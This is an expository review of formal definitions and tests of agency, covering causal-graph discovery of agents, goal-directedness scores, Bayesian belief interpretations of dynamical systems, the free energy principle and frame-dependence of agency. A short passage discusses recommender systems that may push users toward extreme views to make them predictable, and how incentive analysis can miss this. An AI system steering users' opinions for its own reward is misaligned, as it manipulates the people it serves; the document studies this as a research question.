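Here τ maps detailed outcomes to coarse ones, and ω does the same for interventions. In the example, the experimenter lowers the reward for the first action. In the detailed model, the critic revises its prediction and the actor then switches actions, while in the coarse model a single reward-seeker switches directly. Apart from the critic, the two results are the same. The system can therefore be correctly described as two agents or as one, at different levels of detail.

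Because every variable counts as an agent under a constant utility function, Jørgensen and colleagues require a "non-trivial" agent to change its policy in some circumstances. They prove that merging parts can't create a non-trivial agent if none of the parts responds to changes in other rules, provided that the coarse model keeps different inputs distinct. This last condition is necessary. For example, a machine might always accept cheddar and always reject brie, while an observer records both as "cheese". If cheddar becomes more common, the machine will accept "cheese" more often, and the observer will think its policy has changed.

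A mechanised graph can also show influence that a game graph doesn't show. Critics worry that content-recommendation systems push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. In 2021 Everitt and others proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their game graph, nothing the system does to the user's opinions affects its reward, so the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

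Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the prediction model comes from. If developers fit it to past users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content will change the model's predictions and therefore the system's policy. The policy would then adapt to how recommendations alter opinions, which is evidence that the system is influencing users in a goal-directed way. Everitt and others probably had a differently built model in mind, but their graph looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that modellers can trust incentives read from a game graph only if the rules for everything other than decisions don't respond to other rules.

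### Two cases the labelling gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues describe two failures, both of which break the first assumption. They think that in each case the discovery algorithm draws the right arrows but the labelling algorithm produces the wrong labels from them.

One failure occurs when two agents share a utility. In an assistance game, a person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to infer them from what she does. Terminal arrows connect the shared utility to every decision either of them makes, so the labelling algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Treating a well-coordinated team as one agent may be fine for some purposes, but a designer who wants to know whether the robot will defer to the person needs a graph that shows two agents.

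Kenton and colleagues suggest that memory might distinguish one person's decisions from those of a person and a robot. Someone who remembers everything she knew earlier can plan her last decision first and work backwards, without her policies depending on each other in a loop. The person and the robot know different things, so the best policy for each may depend on the other's policy. Kenton and colleagues haven't yet built this into the algorithm. Jørgensen and colleagues treat utilities as functions of variables rather than as variables in the graph. Two people can then both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer, without the graph containing two utility variables that are linked logically rather than causally. This represents shared concerns more tidily, but by itself it doesn't show which decisions belong to which agent.

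The procedure can also miss an agent altogether because the agent's decision has no direct effect on its own utility. Suppose a landlord receives a flat fee of £10 for each day that a market stall opens. Every morning she decides whether to clear snow from the path, and at the same time the stallholder decides whether to open. The stall makes money only if the path is clear. On any given morning, clearing the path doesn't affect the landlord's fee, because the stallholder decides without seeing the path. But if she regularly clears it, the stallholder learns to open.

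The experimenter tests whether the landlord responds to the fee by changing the fee while holding the stallholder's policy fixed. Clearing the path then makes no difference to the landlord's income, so an optimal landlord doesn't respond. The procedure labels both her decision and her fee as chance variables. Kenton and colleagues trace the problem to the causal path from the landlord's policy through the stallholder's policy to the fee. Their second and third assumptions prevent agents from exploiting this path. People exploit such paths whenever they build a reputation or make a credible threat, so the current test can overlook some quite sophisticated agents.

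### Who decides what counts as a rule?

MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify what makes something a mechanism variable. They argue that a modeller can draw the same causal model with or without such variables, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of the two drawings.

Their example is the mouse that can see which side the cheese is on. A modeller might draw its graph with ordinary variables only. That graph has no terminal arrows, so the mouse doesn't count as an agent. Another modeller might treat the cheese's position as part of the rule that determines which moves lead to cheese, and the mouse's direction as its policy. The policy then changes when the experimenter moves the cheese, so the mouse counts as an agent. The two modellers therefore disagree about whether the mouse is an agent, even though they saw the same behaviour. MEG avoids this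 problem because it uses only ordinary causal graphs.

Ryan Carey made a similar objection in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' announcement. Applying the test to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that questions such as whether a spinal reflex is a policy have objectively right answers. Carey thought the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to identify them.

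Everitt agreed that the test relies on dividing up the variables, but replied that repetition provides a natural way to do so. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines. In the first round, the gambler picks a machine and wins or loses, depending on the machine's odds. The gambler's policy in the second round depends on that choice and its result. The modeller then leaves out the first round's choice and result. Because the odds had influenced the later policy through that result, an arrow now runs directly from the odds to the policy. Next, the modeller merges the odds in the two rounds into one variable, and does the same with the policies. This leaves a mechanism edge from the odds to the policy, which is terminal because winning has no further effects in the model. The labelling algorithm then identifies the choice of machine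 as a decision and winning as a utility. The modeller started with a list of ordinary variables and the fact that the game repeats, and didn't have to guess which rules might respond to which.

In the mouse example, this reply distinguishes reacting from adapting. If the cheese moves from round to round and the mouse can see it, its position is an ordinary variable, and "go towards the cheese" is one unchanging policy. To test for adaptation, the experimenter has to change something that persists across rounds, such as by rigging the floor so that a mouse that heads left always ends up on the right. Suppose two mice were equally good at getting cheese before the change. If one learns and the other has a fixed reflex, the first will start heading away from the cheese, while the second will keep heading towards it and missing.

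But the modeller still has to decide how long a round is. A person who hears that the floor is rigged will change direction at once. This is a change of policy if a round is a single move, but if a round is a whole day, the warning is one more observation, and the person's policy was already "head for the cheese, but heed warnings". Repetition replaces an arbitrary labelling of variables with a choice of timescale, which is easier to state and defend. This choice matters most for thermostats and trained networks, whose policies change only when someone redesigns or retrains them.

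## When internal states can be read as beliefs and plans

The agent-device test, MEG and the adaptation test are all based on what a system does or would do. Dennett's intentional stance also attributes beliefs to the system, but none of these tests checks whether anything inside it could serve as a belief. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) works out when a system's internal states can be read as beliefs about the outside world, assuming the observer already knows those states and how each input changes them.

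### One counter, many beliefs

Virgo and colleagues describe a machine by its set of states, its possible inputs, and a rule (possibly random) that gives the next state. An observer then adds a model and an interpretation map. The model gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis about some hidden fact of the world. The interpretation map assigns to each state of the machine a probability distribution over those hypotheses, which is the belief the state stands for.

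The result is a belief interpretation if it meets a consistency condition: whenever an input takes the machine from one state to another, the belief at the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. For a hidden fact that never changes, this means

ψ(h | new state) = ψ(h | old state) × P(input | h) / P(input | old state)

Here ψ is the interpretation map, h is a hypothesis, and the denominator is the probability of the input according to the old belief. If the hidden fact can change, the model must also describe how it changes. The update is then Bayesian filtering, which engineers use to track moving targets. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (2026) derives the filtering update from a general procedure in automata theory, which turns a probabilistic machine into one whose state records what the outputs so far reveal.

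Suppose a counter starts at 0, adds 1 for each "yes" signal and subtracts 1 for each "no". An observer might read the count as a belief about whether some fixed statement is true, based on a sensor that gives the right answer with probability 0.8. If a count of 0 stands for even odds, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each no divides them by 4. A count of 2 therefore means odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. One more yes should raise the odds to 64 to 1, which is what the observer's reading assigns to a count of 3.

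Other sensor accuracies work just as well. The table gives the probability that the statement is true.

| Assumed accuracy | Count −1 | Count 0 | Count 1 | Count 2 | Count 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Every row satisfies the condition. In the last row the sensor is usually wrong, so a yes counts as evidence against the statement. The row for 0.5 is a trivial interpretation, in which every state stands for the same belief, and every machine has a trivial interpretation. The observer also chooses the starting belief. If a count of 0 stands for a probability of 0.01, a count of 2 with an accuracy of 0.8 stands for only 0.14. Taking the counter apart would not show which reading is right, although its designer might know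 which one was intended.

Virgo and colleagues use an accuracy of 0.75 in their version of this example. Their printed formula for the map contains an error, since its two probabilities add to one half and move in the wrong direction. Bayes' rule gives odds of 3ᵏ to 1 at a count of k.

### What the condition excludes

A machine can't have beliefs that depend on information it has discarded. Suppose the signals come from tossing a coin of unknown bias, and the observer wants the machine's states to stand for beliefs about the bias. Someone who initially considers every bias equally likely should give the next toss a 0.75 chance of "yes" after two yeses and no noes, but only 0.55 after eleven yeses and nine noes. The counter stores only the difference between yeses and noes, which is 2 in both cases, so it can't have this interpretation. A machine that keeps separate tallies can have it, along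 with any interpretation that fits the counter, because the two tallies determine their difference.

A counter that stops at 3 fails for another reason. A further yes leaves it at 3, but Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 4. As long as the hidden fact is fixed and the sensor is imperfect, only trivial interpretations satisfy the condition. A perfect sensor solves the problem, because the first signal produces certainty and further signals of the same kind don't change it. Virgo and colleagues would call a contrary signal "subjectively impossible", since the machine's belief gave it zero probability, and the condition doesn't restrict what a machine does after such an input.

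If the hidden fact can change, the condition excludes hardly anything. An observer can interpret any deterministic machine as having beliefs about an imagined exact copy of itself that receives the same inputs. Each state of the machine then represents certainty that the copy is in that state too. For example, a light switch in the "up" position represents certainty that a hidden switch is up. When someone flips the real switch, the imagined one flips too, and the new belief is the one Bayes' rule requires. This interpretation is uninformative, even though it avoids the trivial case of assigning the same belief to every state.

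The condition is too strict for noisy machines. Virgo and colleagues show that it depends only on which transitions are possible, however improbable. Suppose that once in a million steps, electrical interference sets the counter to a random number, which could be any number. A counter at 2 that receives a yes might then move to 3, 40 or −7, and all of these states would have to stand for the same posterior belief. Every state must therefore stand for the same belief, so the counter has only trivial interpretations, even though it updates correctly 999,999 times in a million.

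Real circuits and living cells are noisy, so exact consistency is the wrong standard for them. One could instead measure the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the belief at each new state and the correct posterior, and average it over the transitions that actually happen. The faulty counter's average gap would be at most one in a million. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating but leave them to future work. The observer would have to choose a tolerance for any such condition.

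### Adding actions and a goal

A system that only updates beliefs is a reasoner, not an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach to systems that act. The observer supplies a POMDP, or partly observed decision problem, including its rewards. The system solves the problem if its interpreted beliefs follow Bayes' rule, allowing for its own actions, and its output in every state is the best action given the belief that state represents. The system never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

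Suppose the counter is part of a fire alarm that rings at a count of 2 or more, and the signals come from a smoke sensor. The observer proposes that each moment of ringing is worth 1 if there is a fire and −10 if there isn't, while silence is worth 0. Ringing affects neither the fire nor the sensor, so the alarm should ring whenever the odds of a fire are better than 10 to 1. If the sensor's accuracy is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 at a count of 1 and 16 to 1 at a count of 2, so the alarm does the right thing in every state. If the accuracy is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1 and 81 to 1, so the alarm is still right, and would be even if a false alarm were worth −50. An observer can therefore explain the same threshold by a mediocre sensor and a moderate penalty for false alarms, or by a good sensor and a high penalty.

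Adding actions rules out the trivial interpretation of this alarm. If every state stood for the same belief, the same action would be best in all of them, but the alarm rings in some states and not in others. The imaginary copy is still possible, however, because the observer can add a reward for doing whatever the machine does in each state. Any deterministic system then solves the resulting problem perfectly.

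Biehl and Virgo also give an example in which actions do affect the hidden state, taken from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, giving the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output switches from one action to the other at 0.1188.

Biehl and Virgo leave the real environment out of their definition because they want to separate consistent beliefs from correct ones. An alarm installed above a toaster will often ring when there is no fire. The belief behind the ringing is false, but it follows from the signals and the model, and ringing is the best response to it. MEG scores the mouse misled by a draught as a perfect avoider of cheese, but an observer using Biehl and Virgo's definition can say that the mouse wants cheese and has a false belief about where it is.

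The system's origin doesn't matter either. An alarm that an engineer designed and an identical one that came together by accident have the same states and transitions, so they have the same interpretations. Biehl and Virgo contrast this with the adaptation test, which depends on how a system came to be. Suppose the penalty for a false alarm rises from 10 to 100. With a sensor accuracy of 0.8, the best threshold is now a count of 4. An engineer who knew this would change the design, which is the kind of response the adaptation test checks for. An alarm that nobody adjusts still rings at a count of 2, and it solves the original decision problem as well as before.

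### Beliefs attributed from outside

An observer often can't see a system's internal states. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) therefore consider only its outward behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* and the less technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They pair the system with an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success. The environment represents the system's beliefs, and the system's goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success.

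Their main theorem is that a policy can be the only best one for some goal and set of beliefs if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy amounts to a lottery over deterministic policies, so it can't do better than the best of them. If the random policy is optimal, every policy in the lottery must be optimal too, so it isn't the only best one. Conversely, any deterministic policy is the only best one under the contrived belief that all other behaviour guarantees failure.

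McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as the agent-device test tries to do. The theorem shows only that an explanation in terms of goals always exists. The test can give a contrived explanation a low prior weight, so the theorem only partly undermines it.

The papers also show that the attributed beliefs can follow an unexpected kind of Bayesian updating. Suppose a player's first move has a 0.9 chance of winning a prize and leading to room X. Otherwise, it wins nothing and leads to room Y. The rooms look identical, but in X button A wins a second prize, while in Y only button B wins anything. By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the player is probably in X. But if the player needs only one prize, pressing A gives a 0.9 chance of having at least one, whereas pressing B guarantees it.

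The best player therefore acts as if it were sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. The attributed belief is based on what the system has observed and on the assumption that the system has not yet succeeded, even when it probably has. An observer who infers beliefs from actions could easily mistake this for a factual error. The observer can restore ordinary updating by redescribing the environment so that success happens at most once.

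Limits on memory change both results. Consider a driver who can get home only by taking the second of two identical exits, but can't remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who always exits or never exits won't get home. Tossing a coin at each exit works a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do, so the only optimal policy is random. Value-laden filtering also fails, because once the driver has passed the first exit, the best action under an updated belief is to take the next one for certain, but the driver still tosses a coin. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may eventually help observers rank attributions, since a belief that takes unlimited memory to act on is a poor explanation of a forgetful system.

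### Regulators and their models

The idea that successful systems must contain models of the world dates back at least to Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their proof covers only regulators with no unnecessary complexity, and researchers have since built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for every regulator in its framework, but shows only that an observer can interpret the regulator as having a model. Unlike Richens and Everitt's result about causal models, this theorem does not cover adapting to new conditions.

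For example, suppose a valve has to keep the water level in a tank between 2 and 4. At each step, the level rises by 1 if the valve is open and falls by 1 if it is closed. A sensor reports "high" at 4, "middle" at 3 and "low" at 2. The valve closes on "high", opens on "low" and otherwise stays as it is. If it starts open at level 2, the level goes 3, 4, 3, 2 and repeats forever. The level is always 2 or 3 when the valve is open, and 3 or 4 when it is closed.

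Virgo and colleagues use those sets as the beliefs, which describe what is possible but not how probable it is. An open valve stands for the belief that the level is 2 or 3. After one step with the valve open, the level must be 3 or 4. If the sensor then reports "high", the level is 4 and the valve closes, which fits the belief that the level is 3 or 4. If the sensor reports "middle", the level must be 3, but the valve stays open, which still stands only for "2 or 3". The theorem allows this loss of information because a regulator need not store more than its task requires.

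The general proof follows the same pattern. A good regulator has a set of joint regulator-environment states that all meet the target and that the system never leaves. For each regulator state, the observer identifies which environment states can accompany it, and the resulting sets of environment states form consistent beliefs. The converse also holds, so a regulator is good exactly when it has such beliefs.

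A doorstop is a good regulator too. It has only one state, so under the theorem it has only one belief, that the door is where it should be and will stay there. The observer can make the model of the door as elaborate as they like, but the belief never changes. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who rules out suspects one by one. Each clue changes the detective's belief, which determines where the detective looks next. They call such a system highly intertwined with its environment and expect many systems of interest to lie between the doorstop and the detective, but they haven't yet defined a measure of intertwinedness.

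Control engineers have a version of this idea, the internal model principle, by which a successful controller must, under certain conditions, reproduce the behaviour of whatever disturbs it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an internal model in this sense always yields a belief interpretation, but a thin one. For example, when a telescope has locked on to a star and turns at the same rate as the sky, the angle of its motor can be read as a belief about where the star is. That belief changes correctly from minute to minute, but no observation ever affects it.

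The principle also needs strong assumptions. The controller has to bring the system to its target from any starting point, keep it there, and then run without feedback. A gust of wind would violate the no-feedback condition, because the telescope would have to respond to the disturbance to stay on target. The standard version further assumes that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify.

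### The free energy principle

The free energy principle is more ambitious, claiming that a wide class of physical systems must look as if they infer what is happening around them. Karl Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) separates a system's internal states from external states by a Markov blanket, made up of sensory and active states. External states affect internal states only through the sensory states, and internal states affect external states only through the active ones. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the key intuition is that a system can maintain a steady state despite disturbances only if its internal states in some sense model the external ones and perform approximate Bayesian inference about them.

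The beliefs come from averages. Suppose that whenever a stone's surface is at 20 °C, its core averages 18 °C and the surrounding air averages 23 °C. A core temperature of 18 °C then stands for a belief about the air temperature, a bell curve centred on 23 °C. Because the model comes from the stone's actual surroundings, the observer gets a single preferred belief where the consistency condition would allow many. The principle also covers approximate inference. In their 2021 paper, Virgo and colleagues found rough counterparts in the principle for the machine, the model and the interpretation map, but could not say whether the beliefs satisfy any consistency condition. Without one, the averages show which air temperature goes with a given core temperature, but not whether changes in the core temperature amount to good reasoning.

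In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found errors in the derivation. Some papers define a Markov blanket by the absence of direct influence between inside and outside. Others define it statistically, so that once the blanket's state is known, the internal states carry no further information about the external ones. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. The stone, for example, meets the first definition but can fail the second. Air affects the core only through the surface, but the core warms slowly and so retains a trace of earlier weather. That trace can carry information about today's air that the present surface temperature doesn't.

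Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the original argument's central lemma, which says that an observer can always rewrite the motion of the internal and active states in terms of a suitable encoded belief. Even where the lemma holds, it doesn't follow that the encoded belief equals the correct posterior. The argument infers this because the slope of the gap between them is zero, but a gap can have zero slope without being zero. Biehl and colleagues conclude that the argument doesn't justify the Bayesian reading. They add that newer versions differ in important ways, and that their objections don't affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

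Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) with a simple chain that does produce a blanket. In it, sensory states don't act directly on internal states, and active states don't act directly on external ones. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the labels still make sense in such a chain, since a state that doesn't directly affect the internal states can hardly be called "sensory".

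A later paper, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), looks for blankets around simulated chemical spots that grow and divide. It says the inferential reading requires both a blanket and a smooth map relating the average internal and external states. It also reports the "Markov blanket trick" objection, which is that an observer can draw a blanket around any dynamics after the fact and redescribe them as inference, making the claim of inference hard to refute. The imaginary copy of the light switch has the same weakness.

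### Ruling out empty interpretations

An interpretation can be empty in several ways, and no single requirement rules out all of them. Requiring beliefs to vary with the system's state rules out the doorstop. Requiring them to respond to evidence as well rules out the telescope while it is locked on. The light switch meets both requirements, so the remaining problem is the model.

One solution is to accept only models that are accurate in the system's real surroundings, much as the free energy principle does. This would rule out the interpretation with a hidden switch that copies the real one, because no such switch exists. But it would also rule out every interpretation that involves a false model, including the one that made sense of the mouse in the draught. A more lenient rule would accept models that were accurate where the system evolved, learned or was designed to work. It would accept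 the mouse's model, because smells usually come from the side where the cheese is. But it would also make the system's origin relevant again, which Biehl and Virgo deliberately avoided.

Another solution is to prefer interpretations that are shorter than a direct description of the machine. A copy of the machine is no shorter, so it gains nothing. The fire alarm's interpretation needs only a starting belief, a sensor accuracy and a penalty for false alarms to give the right output at every count. However, "ring at 2 or more" is shorter still, so by this standard the alarm is a device. Beliefs and goals would start to shorten the description if a system used the same belief for many decisions. For instance, the alarm might also unlock the exits, shut off the gas and call the fire brigade, each at a threshold that matched the harm of doing it by mistake.

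## What the observer chooses before the test begins

Before running any of these tests, the observer has to make choices that the test can't check. The agent-device test needs a list of goals and devices, MEG needs a set of target variables, the adaptation test needs a division into variables and rules, and a belief interpretation needs a model of the hidden facts. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no improved test could avoid such choices. They call these choices a reference frame and hold that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one.

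Their argument is philosophical, and they say themselves that they offer neither a formal proof nor a rigorous definition of a frame. It starts from a definition of agency by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions. An agent:

- has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings;
- is the source of its own actions;
- has a goal;
- adapts what it does in the light of that goal.

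Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can judge each condition only after making some independent and arbitrary choice. Because an agent has to meet all four conditions, they conclude that agency is also relative to those choices.

The argument supports the claim that a verdict on any system is incomplete until the observer states the frame. The stronger claim, that the verdict changes with the frame, holds only where reasonable frames disagree, and a system might meet all four conditions in every reasonable frame. How much the frame matters therefore depends on how much each of the observer's choices can change the verdict.

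### Where the system ends

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick can count as part of them or as one of the objects around them. Abel and colleagues think nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries with their surroundings.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that in reinforcement learning, where the observer draws the boundary can change the performance a theorem guarantees for a program. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. An observer can treat the shrinking as the last thing the environment does or the first thing the program does, and the program behaves identically either way. Suppose that half the screens lead to a reward of 1 and half to a reward of 0, but they look the same once shrunk, so the program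 predicts 0.5 for all of them. This prediction is exactly right if the shrinking is part of the environment, but wrong by 0.5 for every screen if the shrinking is part of the program. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in the first case but only −0.5 in the second, although the program earns an average of 0.5 in both.

According to Jiang, the boundary affects the value of each state, the optimal policy and the reward that an optimal policy would earn. It doesn't affect the average reward that a given policy earns. (Abel and colleagues cite one of Jiang's numbered propositions for this, but that proposition is about whether data can verify a theorem's assumptions.)

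MEG and the agent-device test both compare a system's behaviour with the best behaviour available, so the boundary can change their results too. A game adapted from one of Jiang's examples shows how large the change can be. A robot pulls one of two levers and then opens one of two doors. The left lever puts a prize behind door A 90 per cent of the time, and the right lever does so 60 per cent of the time. Otherwise the prize is behind door B. The doors are glass, but the robot's camera is too blurry to show the prize. The robot always pulls the left lever and opens door A.

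If the observer counts the camera as part of the environment, the robot receives only a blurred image, and each of its two choices is the single best one. Its MEG for getting the prize is therefore 2 × 0.69, or 1.39 nats. If the observer counts the camera as part of the robot, the robot receives a clear view of the prize. An ideal player with that view would open whichever door had the prize and wouldn't care which lever it pulled, so the lever choice scores nothing. The robot opens the right door 90 per cent of the time, which gives it a total of 0.37 nats.

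One could reply that these are scores for two different systems. A person weighs more with a stick than without it, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply, and say that their argument doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The two scores also measure different things. The higher one measures how well the robot's controller uses the information it receives, while the lower one measures how well the whole machine, including its poor camera, uses the scene in front of it. Moving the boundary from one side of the camera to the other changes the score only because the camera loses information.

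Living things may determine their own boundaries. *A Matter of Time* (2026) defines a system as autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that make it up. A cell that keeps rebuilding its membrane therefore has a boundary that no observer had to choose. The theory still requires a timescale, because the constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. It also offers no obvious boundary for a robot that does not repair itself.

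### Which variables to include

When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues argue that any formal way to draw this distinction depends on the choice of causal variables, and they cite Kenton and colleagues, who say the same about the adaptation test.

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how the modeller's choice of variables changes the test's result. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. One modeller includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the reading. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the temperature scale changed, so the test labels the blueprint a decision and correctness a utility. A second modeller leaves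 out the blueprint. A change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the test labels the thermometer the decision. A third modeller includes the blueprint but leaves out correctness. The designer adjusts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer, so the test labels the thermometer the utility.

If a model leaves out a utility variable, the variables that cause it are generally labelled as utilities instead. Leaving out a decision variable generally shifts the decision label to the variables it affects. In the mouse-on-ice example, a model without the cheese would label the mouse's position as its utility, as if the mouse simply liked the right-hand square.

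Abel and colleagues make a stronger claim than this, that a modeller can find an agent with one plausible set of variables and none with another. All three modellers of the thermometer find one agent and disagree only about where to put the labels. The mouse that MacDermott and colleagues describe supports the claim better, because it counts as an agent only if the modeller includes mechanism variables.

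An observer can also miss an agent by leaving everything it cares about out of the model. A model containing only the mouse's direction and the weather would show no adaptation, but only because evidence was missing, and adding the cheese would correct this. Mistaking a mechanism for an agent is a more serious error. In the example of the machine that accepts cheddar and rejects brie, recording both as "cheese" made a fixed rule look adaptive.

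Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables rules out frames like this. An observer should know exactly how to measure and set each variable. Each variable's values should cover every possible outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. "Cheese" fails the requirement about setting variables, because an experimenter told to put cheese in the machine wouldn't know which kind to use, and the machine's response depends on the kind.

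### Which goals, and how rational

Any behaviour fits some goal, as Dennett's lectern example shows. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs a principle for setting such goals aside. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity, an obvious candidate, is not enough on its own.

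They split the explanation of a policy into a reward function, which represents the goal, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's rationality and all of its biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, at least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Makes the best move | Cheese is good |
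| Makes the worst move | Cheese is bad |
| Does what this mouse does, whatever the reward | Everything is worth zero |
| Makes the best move | Doing what this mouse does is good |

Watching the mouse for longer doesn't help, because the pairs predict the same behavior in every situation. More generally, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

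Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the sensible pair, a mouse that likes cheese and makes good moves, needs 1,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs only a little more, say 1,010 bits. Constructing either of the last two pairs from the policy adds a few more bits, for a total of perhaps 1,020. The empty explanations therefore can't be much more complex than the sensible one, and they may be much simpler. The program for the mouse that hates cheese and makes the worst moves needs only a couple of minus signs more than the program for the sensible pair.

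The proof assumes a programming language that can express these steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language specifically to express the sensible pair in a single symbol. They also conjecture that for humans the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the empty ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity would favour the empty explanations.

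The planner that ignores its reward function is effectively a device, so the result applies to telling agents from devices as well as to identifying goals. It resembles the limit that a prior over all programs places on the agent-device test.

The tests avoid the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually makes a best move. MacDermott and colleagues assume that it behaves as randomly as its level of success allows. Because they include levels worse than chance, their score can't distinguish the cheese-lover from the incompetent cheese-hater. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational, and no observation can supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. The infants who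 expected a ball to take the most efficient path seem to have relied on such an assumption.

The adaptation test depends less on this choice. Any pair that fits the mouse's behaviour has to reproduce its responses to changes in the ice, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between the pairs to establish that the mouse adapts.

### Adapting to what?

In 1963 the engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. Abel and colleagues give the example of a policy that assigns an action to each input. The policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in the rule that assigns actions counts.

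This shows that "adaptive" is an incomplete description, but the choices that complete it need not be arbitrary. The adaptation test counts only changes that depend on the effects of the system's actions, so it excludes the sluice gate with corroding hinges. Two experimenters who use the same variables will agree to exclude the gate, though they might still disagree about how long a round lasts.

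### How finely to record behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score may depend on whether a variable has two values or many. A simple example shows that this effect can reverse a ranking.

A mouse has four possible moves, one of which leads to the cheese. It makes that move 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The leaf in the draught had the same probabilities, and both have an MEG of 0.45 nats. A mouse that chooses evenly among the four moves scores zero.

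If the observer now records only whether each move was "toward" or "not toward" the cheese, the first mouse has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. These are fairly close to an even split, so its score falls to 0.08. The random mouse has probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, which are further from an even split, so it scores 0.13. The random mouse now looks as if it avoids cheese, and it seems more goal-directed than the first mouse.

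Recording movements in very fine detail also changes the scores. In the last row of the table, the observer distinguishes 100 movements. One leads to the cheese, and each mouse spreads its misses evenly over the other 99.

| What the observer records | Mouse that goes to the cheese 70% of the time | Mouse that goes to the cheese 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Toward" or "not toward" | 0.08 | 0.13 |
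| Four moves | 0.45 | 0 |
| 100 movements | 2.62 | 0.60 |

The scores change because "uniform guessing" means something different in each row. A mouse that picks evenly among four moves is not picking evenly between two categories or among 100 movements. An observer who knows that "not toward" covers three moves can correct for this by comparing the mouse with a baseline of ¼ and ¾ instead of ½ and ½. The scores in the top row then return to 0.45 and 0. Dividing the ¾ among the 99 misses restores the same scores in the bottom row.

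The observer still has to choose a baseline, meaning what the mouse would do if it didn't care about the cheese. An experimenter could partly settle that by watching how the mouse moves when there is no cheese.

One comparison is the same in every row, even without the correction. If the observer uses the version of MEG that scores worse-than-random systems negatively, the top row becomes 0.08 and −0.13, and the 70 per cent mouse scores higher however finely the observer records its moves. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defines its measures of agenthood relative to stated ways of observing a system and stated time horizons, and compares systems only when those choices match. It denies that this makes the results an arbitrary effect of the observer.

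### Relative but real?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* raises the main objection to this approach: if agency depends on the observer's frame, it can't be an objective feature of a system. The paper proposes classifying systems by how they process information instead. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also finds the intentional stance unsatisfactory and argues for a theory that explains how an agent itself initiates an action.

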